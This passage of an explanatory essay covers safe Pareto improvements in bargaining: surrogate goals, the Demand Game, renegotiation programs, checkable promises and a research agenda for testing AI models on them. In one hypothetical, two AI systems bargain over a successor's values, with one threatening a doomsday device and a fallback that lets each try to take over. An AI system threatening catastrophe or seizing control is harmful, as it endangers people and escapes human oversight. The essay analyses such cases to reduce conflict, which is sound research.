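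Baumann replies that the agent could also come to value keeping its new goals, though he admits it is unclear how to build this in without blocking other useful changes. He thinks the problem would not arise for an agent that follows updateless decision theory, which means choosing the best policy in advance and sticking to it. Such an agent would not need to change its goals, because it would take threats against the surrogate goal seriously as a policy that served its original goal.

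## Safe Pareto improvements that make failed bargaining less costly

A surrogate goal makes an executed threat harmless to its target without changing how often the target concedes. The same idea can help two parties that are both making demands. They bargain exactly as they otherwise would, but if their demands clash, something less harmful replaces the fight. Such a change is a safe Pareto improvement if it leaves no party worse off, and some better off, whatever the parties' original strategies were.

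Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, introduced the term for principals who leave a decision to agents they trust. Let *G* be the game the principals face and *G′* an altered game that they could tell their agents to play instead. Π(*G*) is the outcome the agents would reach in *G*, and *u* gives each principal's payoff by its real preferences. Then *G′* is a safe Pareto improvement on *G* if

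*u*(Π(*G′*)) ≥ *u*(Π(*G*))

for every principal, with certainty. The principals don't need to know which outcome the agents would reach in either game, or even how likely each outcome is. They only need to know how the two outcomes are related.

Requiring certainty that neither principal ends up worse off rules out some deals that would be better for both on average. Suppose two agents always reach a deal worth 4 to one principal and nothing to the other, with even odds of who gets the 4. Each principal can expect 2, so a deal worth 3 to each would have a higher expected value for both. But as Oesterheld and Conitzer point out in a similar example, switching to that deal isn't safe, because the principal that would have got 4 gets only 3.

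### The Demand Game

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's main example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want the oil-rich desert between them. Each country chooses whether to raise an army and whether to demand the desert. Each parliament leaves these choices to a commission of experts. The table gives Aliceland's payoff first.

| | Bobbesia: army, demands | Bobbesia: army, refrains | Bobbesia: no army, demands | Bobbesia: no army, refrains |
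|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aliceland: army, demands | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Aliceland: army, refrains | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Aliceland: no army, demands | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Aliceland: no army, refrains | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Having an army is better whatever the other country does, because a country with an army can invade one without. Both countries therefore raise armies and then play a game of Chicken, in which they go to war if both demand the desert. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each demands the desert a quarter of the time, so they go to war one time in 16. But the parliaments can't be sure that their commissions will follow this equilibrium or any other.

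Suppose the parliaments instead forbid the commissions to raise armies, and reward them according to this table:

| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Aliceland demands | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| Aliceland refrains | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

When both countries demand the desert without armies, there is no war and each country has an actual payoff of 1. The parliaments still penalise the commissions as if war had broken out, so the commissions face the same incentives as before.

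Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that this change is safe under two assumptions. The first is that the commissions never choose an option that is worse than some other option whatever the opponent does, and that removing such options doesn't affect their choices. The second is that the commissions play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs. Commissions that would both have demanded the desert with armies will then both demand it without armies, and each country gets 1 instead of −3. Every other pair of choices gives the countries the same payoffs as before.

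The penalty is essential. If the parliaments banned armies but rewarded the commissions according to the true payoffs, each commission would do best to demand the desert whatever the other did, and each country would get 1. A country that would have got 2 without the change, because its opponent gave way, would then be worse off.

Each parliament also has to make its instruction conditional on the other parliament giving the same one, because a country that disarmed alone would lose 5. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that such instructions form a program equilibrium, provided each country expects at least as much from the original game as it could guarantee itself against an opponent whose only aim was to harm it.

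The assumption that names don't matter is the more doubtful one. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that people often coordinate on whichever option stands out, as Schelling observed. Lamparth and colleagues found that the wording of a crisis scenario easily swayed language models. A commission of such models might demand the desert more readily when a clash meant a fine than when it meant war, even if the numbers were identical.

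One party can sometimes make a safe Pareto improvement alone. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, one robot is tempted to steal from a shared resource, so a second robot guards it, which lowers both owners' payoffs. If the first robot's owner rules out stealing, the second robot can stop guarding, and the owners' payoffs rise from 1 and 2 to 4 each. In a more complicated version, the robots also choose between two projects, and each owner prefers a different one. The first owner must also adjust its robot's preferences so that ruling out stealing doesn't change which project the robots choose. Otherwise, the second owner might fear a worse result and retaliate.

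### Simulated conflict

Two parties that would otherwise fight could agree to make the same demands as before but, if those demands clash, to simulate the fight and honour the result. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes a simpler version, a lottery that gives each side the disputed territory with the same probability as a war would.

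Suppose A has a 60 percent chance of winning a fight that would cost each side 10 percent of the stakes. On average, fighting would give A 50 percent of the stakes and B 30 percent. A lottery with the same odds would give them 60 and 40 percent, because it preserves A's advantage and saves both sides the cost of fighting.

The lottery requires the sides to agree on the odds. If each thinks it has a 70 percent chance of winning, no lottery matches both beliefs, though a simulation that both trust could still decide the outcome. An accurate simulation would need information about each side's strength and plans, which the sides might want to keep secret. The loser would also still have its real weapons, so something must bind it to accept defeat. DiGiovanni mentions two historical precedents, single combat and "counting coup" (in which Plains Indian warriors won honour by touching an enemy),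 but notes that both differ from the AI case in important ways.

### A renegotiation program

Simulated conflict is one example of renegotiation, in which each party keeps its original strategy but adds a fallback in case the strategies clash. When the parties are programs that can read each other, the simplest version works like this:

```
if the other program does not renegotiate:
    do what my original program would do
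else:
    result = outcome of my original program
             against the other's original program
    if my fallback for result = the other's fallback for result:
        carry out my part of the fallback
    else:
        carry out my part of result
```

If the original programs would reach an efficient deal, the fallback is simply that deal.

DiGiovanni gives the example of two AI systems negotiating over which values to build into a successor. System A's original program demands 50 percent of the successor's values no matter what. System B's original program demands 80 percent and triggers a doomsday device if A refuses. These demands add up to 130 percent, so B triggers the device.

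Both systems now add the same fallback, under which each may try to take over but neither may use a doomsday device. A still demands 50 percent and B still demands 80. Their programs calculate that the original strategies would set off the device, check that the fallbacks match, and carry out the fallback instead. The resulting struggle may still be violent, but it is better for both than mutual ruin. If only one system had added a fallback, or the fallbacks had differed, B would have triggered the device.

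### How much renegotiation can guarantee

A change that would benefit everyone may still fail if some party would rather not take part. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore asked when each player would independently choose renegotiation, given its beliefs about what the other will do. They did not assume these beliefs were correct, so players could still make incompatible demands.

They proved that, under certain assumptions, each player is at least as well off in expectation using programs that guarantee it the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome. In symbols, if *E* is the set of efficient outcomes, player *i* gets at least

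min *uᵢ*(*a*) over all *a* in *E*.

The Pareto meet minimum is a set of payoffs, one for each player, that leaves neither player worse off than if it had fully conceded to the other.

In the data-centre game of Chicken, the efficient outcomes are the equal split and the two 80–20 splits. Each company gets $20,000 in its worst efficient outcome, so the guarantee is $20,000 each. Without the guarantee, each company would lose $10,000 when both agents insisted.

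To reach this guarantee, each program lists the fallbacks it would accept, and the programs choose from those on both lists. The studio's agent adds every outcome that gives the drug company exactly $20,000 and the studio between $20,000 and $80,000. The drug company's agent does the same with the roles reversed. The only outcome both agents add is $20,000 for each company, for example by giving each 20 racks and leaving 60 idle.

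The studio's agent may have a reason to risk leaving 60 racks idle, even though the companies could share them. It may believe that the drug company's agent will probably accept 20 racks during renegotiation. If the studio's agent also listed the equal split, the drug company's agent would have a reason to remove the 80–20 split from its own list. DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that the guarantee can't be any higher in general, because in any game of this kind some beliefs lead the players to do no better.

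The guarantee is most useful when conflict would be worse than surrender. If the two companies could divide the racks in any way, the efficient outcomes would include one company getting nothing, so the guarantee would fall to zero. That is still better than losing $10,000 in court. But if a fight would leave each side with 40 percent of the stakes, as an ordinary lawsuit might, a guarantee of zero adds nothing.

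### What the guarantee assumes

The programs must be able to read each other's code exactly and check whether it follows the renegotiation template. Both players must know all the payoffs and choose their programs independently and at the same time. They must also share a rule for choosing among the fallbacks on both lists. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that the players have no reason to bargain over this rule, since they could adjust their lists to reach the same result under any rule.

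Each player must also be certain that the other will not punish it for being willing to renegotiate or for adding the extra fallbacks to its list. The argument for this assumption is that the additions never make the other player worse off, so that player has no reason to retaliate. The theorem shows only that renegotiation is no worse in expectation, so players must also choose it when they are indifferent.

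DiGiovanni credits Lukas Finnveden with noticing a weakness in the assumption about punishment. The program in the proof offers its extra fallbacks no matter how hard the other player bargains during renegotiation. Suppose the drug company's agent would have accepted an 80–20 split at that stage to stay out of court. With the extra fallbacks, it gets the same $20,000 even if it refuses the split, so it loses nothing by holding out for more. The studio might then get $20,000 instead of $80,000, which gives it a reason not to offer the extra fallbacks.

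DiGiovanni thinks the program could avoid this by making its offer only to opponents that don't bargain harder because of it, but has not yet formally confirmed that this fix works. Another worry is that players might set their demands using crude information about each other, such as whether the opponent renegotiates at all. An agent that refused to renegotiate might then demand more from every agent willing to renegotiate.

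### Promises that others can check afterwards

Few real parties can inspect each other's decision-making, so *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies commitments that others can check by watching what happens. Courts could enforce such commitments, and a party that broke one could lose its reputation.

In their example, melting ice opens a seaway between two countries, and both claim it. Each can announce its claim or send its navy.

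| | Second country announces | Second country sends navy |
|---|---|---|
| First country announces | 2, 2 | 0, 5 |
| First country sends navy | 5, 0 | −10, −10 |

Each country could also claim the other's established waters, but the international outrage would favour its opponent. If both made such a claim, one with its navy and the other by announcement, the first would get 8 and the second would lose 1. That total of 7 is the highest available, so no fixed agreement can satisfy both countries if each expects about 5.

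They can still improve on the original game by playing what Sauerberg and Oesterheld call a token game. Each country secretly writes "announce" or "navy" on a piece of paper, and they reveal the papers together. A public random draw, with odds agreed in advance for each pair of answers, then determines what the countries actually do. They set the odds so that a payoff of *v* in the original game becomes 0.6*v* + 2 on average:

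| | Second country writes "announce" | Second country writes "navy" |
|---|---|---|
| First country writes "announce" | 3.2, 3.2 | 2, 5 |
| First country writes "navy" | 5, 2 | −4, −4 |

The paper prints −5.5 for two navies, but its rule gives −4. If only the first country writes "navy", it gets 8 with probability two thirds and −1 with probability one third, so it gets 5 on average and the second country gets 2. The rule raises every payoff below 5 and leaves 5 unchanged. Because it only rescales the payoffs, each country should write down what it would otherwise have done.

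If both countries write "navy", they still go to war half the time. In the Demand Game, the parliaments could make a clash harmless to the countries because the penalty fell on the commissions. Countries that play the game directly bear the penalty themselves, so removing it would change their incentives. Parties that can't delegate to agents with altered goals may therefore have to keep some real risk of conflict.

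Disarmament, a promise not to use certain options, is also easy to check. The robot owner who rules out stealing makes such a promise. Deciding whether any such improvement exists is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known. But a computer can quickly decide whether a token game like the one for the seaway would help.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also consider parties that can credibly reveal what they would have done by default. If all of them can, they can jointly replace any wasteful outcome with a better one. Others can easily check whether the parties carry out the replacement, but a party may struggle to prove what it would otherwise have done.

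### Higher demands when failure hurts less

Parties may demand more once failure hurts them less, which is the central difficulty with all these methods. A safe Pareto improvement makes everyone better off for any given set of original strategies, but parties who expect the improvement may choose different original strategies, much as insured drivers may take less care.

The earlier example of two systems dividing 100 units of computing power shows the danger. In the equilibrium where they choose at random, each has a one-in-three chance of committing to demand 60 units, and each receives 46.7 units on average.

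Now suppose the systems replace real fights with simulated ones, so that a clash leaves each with 40 units instead of 20. If they still committed a third of the time, each could expect 48.9 units. But a system that thinks the other will commit with probability *s* now expects 60 − 20*s* units from committing and 50 − 10*s* from waiting. Committing is therefore better unless the other is certain to commit, in which case both choices give 40 units. If both systems therefore always commit, each gets 40 units, less than it could expect with real fights.

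The penalty in the Demand Game stops the commissions from becoming bolder. But the parliaments no longer fear war, so they might appoint more aggressive commissions. The penalty can prevent higher demands only if it matters to whoever decides how hard to bargain.

### Two independence conditions

A party might agree to a safe Pareto improvement only if doing so wouldn't lead its counterpart to demand more. DiGiovanni proposes two ways to make this condition precise:

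- **Participation independence.** An agent makes the same demands as it would have made if its counterpart had not taken part.
- **Foreknowledge independence.** An agent makes the same demands as it would have made if it had known in advance that its counterpart would not take part.

An agent can satisfy participation independence and still violate foreknowledge independence. DiGiovanni's example is an agent that demands 60 percent whether or not its counterpart takes part, but would have demanded 50 percent if it had known beforehand that the counterpart wouldn't.

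For example, the studio's agent might expect the drug company's agent to accept a simulated trial in place of a real one, and so commit to demanding 60 racks instead of 50 whether or not the other agent accepts the simulation. The drug company's agent loses nothing by accepting, since it faces a demand for 60 racks either way. But if it refuses the simulation and demands 50 racks, the demands add up to 110 and the companies go to a real court. If the studio's agent had not expected a simulation, it would have demanded 50 racks and the companies would have reached a deal.

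Participation independence protects a party from getting a worse deal because it takes part. It holds automatically in the 2024 model, where neither player can change its program in response to the other's. Foreknowledge independence also prevents extra conflict with parties that don't take part. DiGiovanni calls both definitions provisional and leaves open whether foreknowledge independence is necessary.

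The second condition also looks harder to verify. Others can read a program's code to see what it would demand from an opponent that refused to take part, but not what the developer would have programmed it to demand if they had had different expectations. One possible solution is to give an agent a surrogate goal and then let it make all the bargaining decisions, so that others need to check only the goal.

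Researchers could test current models for both conditions by having them commit to a demand in advance. They would tell one group of models that the counterpart will accept a simulated fight, a second group that it won't, and a third that it probably will. Each model in the third group would set one demand for each case. If a model's two demands differed, it would violate participation independence. If the third group demanded 60 in both cases while the second group demanded 50, the results would show the pattern in DiGiovanni's example.

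### Choosing among several improvements

Parties may agree to make conflict less harmful but disagree about what should replace it. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine a version of the Demand Game in which the parliaments could also agree that Aliceland will peacefully annex the desert if both countries demand it. Both countries would prefer this to war, but only Aliceland prefers it to the original improvement. If each insists on its favourite, they may fail to adopt either and go to war.

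A country can avoid this by accepting whichever safe Pareto improvement the other proposes, as long as no further safe improvement on it is possible. It might get the less favourable version, but it would still avoid war. If the countries' positions are symmetrical, they might naturally settle on an improvement that treats them alike. The lists of fallbacks in the 2024 paper also partly solve the problem, because the two lists overlap even when each player hopes for a different result.

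These answers work better here than in the original dispute. A country that accepts any safe Pareto improvement can't end up worse off than it would by default, while accepting any division of the desert could mean losing all of it. But if the other country expects this flexibility, it may make higher demands from the start, so the independence conditions matter too.

### The gap in the justification

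DiGiovanni describes another problem that Oesterheld identified in the case for safe Pareto improvements. Proving that an improvement is better than the default doesn't prove that it is better than every alternative. In the Demand Game, the proof compares the new instructions with letting the commissions play the original game. But Aliceland's parliament could also order its commission to raise an army and demand the desert. If it is confident that Bobbesia will refrain, it expects a payoff of nearly 2 from this order, which may be more than it expects from the safe improvement.

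DiGiovanni and colleagues try to close this gap by starting from whatever program a player likes best. Aliceland could keep its order to demand the desert and add a fallback in case Bobbesia demands it too. If the fallback doesn't lead Bobbesia to bargain harder, Aliceland loses nothing by adding it. So this answer depends on the same beliefs about punishment as the guarantee.

*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) develops a related theory, in which a principal chooses a game for a group of agents to play. The principal compares games without predicting how the agents would play any one of them, again relying on assumptions about how the outcomes of different games are related. This could help the principal rank several options instead of only checking one against the default.

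### Whether capable AI systems would do this unaided

DiGiovanni thinks AI systems capable of starting a catastrophic war will probably discover and adopt safe Pareto improvements without help, if these benefit everyone, but that the chance of failure is large enough to matter given what such a war could destroy. AI systems might improve in other ways without learning to reason carefully about unfamiliar ways to bargain. They might also turn to these methods only after a conflict had begun, or after they or their developers had made commitments that ruled out using them.

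The objection is strongest against spending much effort on inventing methods that later systems could invent for themselves. It is weaker against keeping those methods available, because even a very capable system can't use a method that an earlier irreversible commitment forbids.

DiGiovanni's 2026 research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk calls this danger "lock-out" and divides it into two kinds. In implementation lock-out, an AI system can no longer adopt a safe Pareto improvement. For example, its developer may have forbidden all changes to its goals, or the system may have committed to fight whenever another party refuses its demand, with no exception for a simulated fight. In incentive lock-out, the parties could still adopt an improvement but no longer have reason to. This might happen if one side had already set its demands expecting conflict to be mild.

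Postponing all commitments could also prevent some safe Pareto improvements. DiGiovanni suggests that it may be harder to give others a reason to take part when one side commits first, and that surrogate goals may have to come before other bargaining commitments. The agenda's intended outputs include a short checklist of warning signs and easy precautions for AI companies, such as including good explanations of these methods in training data.

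The agenda also plans to test current models for specific mistakes:

- Endorsing a commitment that could rule out a safe Pareto improvement, including when a user asks for one.
- Failing to suggest an improvement where it would clearly help.
- Misjudging whether a given change is a safe Pareto improvement.
- Rejecting an improvement because of faulty reasoning about what other parties would do.
- Showing too much confidence about questions on which experts disagree.
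- Making a high-stakes commitment without looking for alternatives, despite having the time and tools to do so.

The tests would start with conversations, then move to negotiations between agents that delegate to other agents, and then to complex games such as the nuclear crises in Project Kahn. The researchers would also check whether models make better choices when given written material about safe Pareto improvements. The agenda includes one preliminary example of a test.

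DiGiovanni expects clear mistakes in only a small fraction of high-stakes negotiations and is unsure how much researchers can learn about later models from current ones. Training models to avoid these mistakes could also have harmful side effects on their bargaining in general, so the agenda focuses on narrow errors. If the tests are less informative than hoped, the researchers plan to work more on the theory and on preparing AI systems to help with it. To prepare these systems, they are building a benchmark of research tasks, such as finding errors in claims about safe Pareto improvements and telling serious objections from superficial ones.
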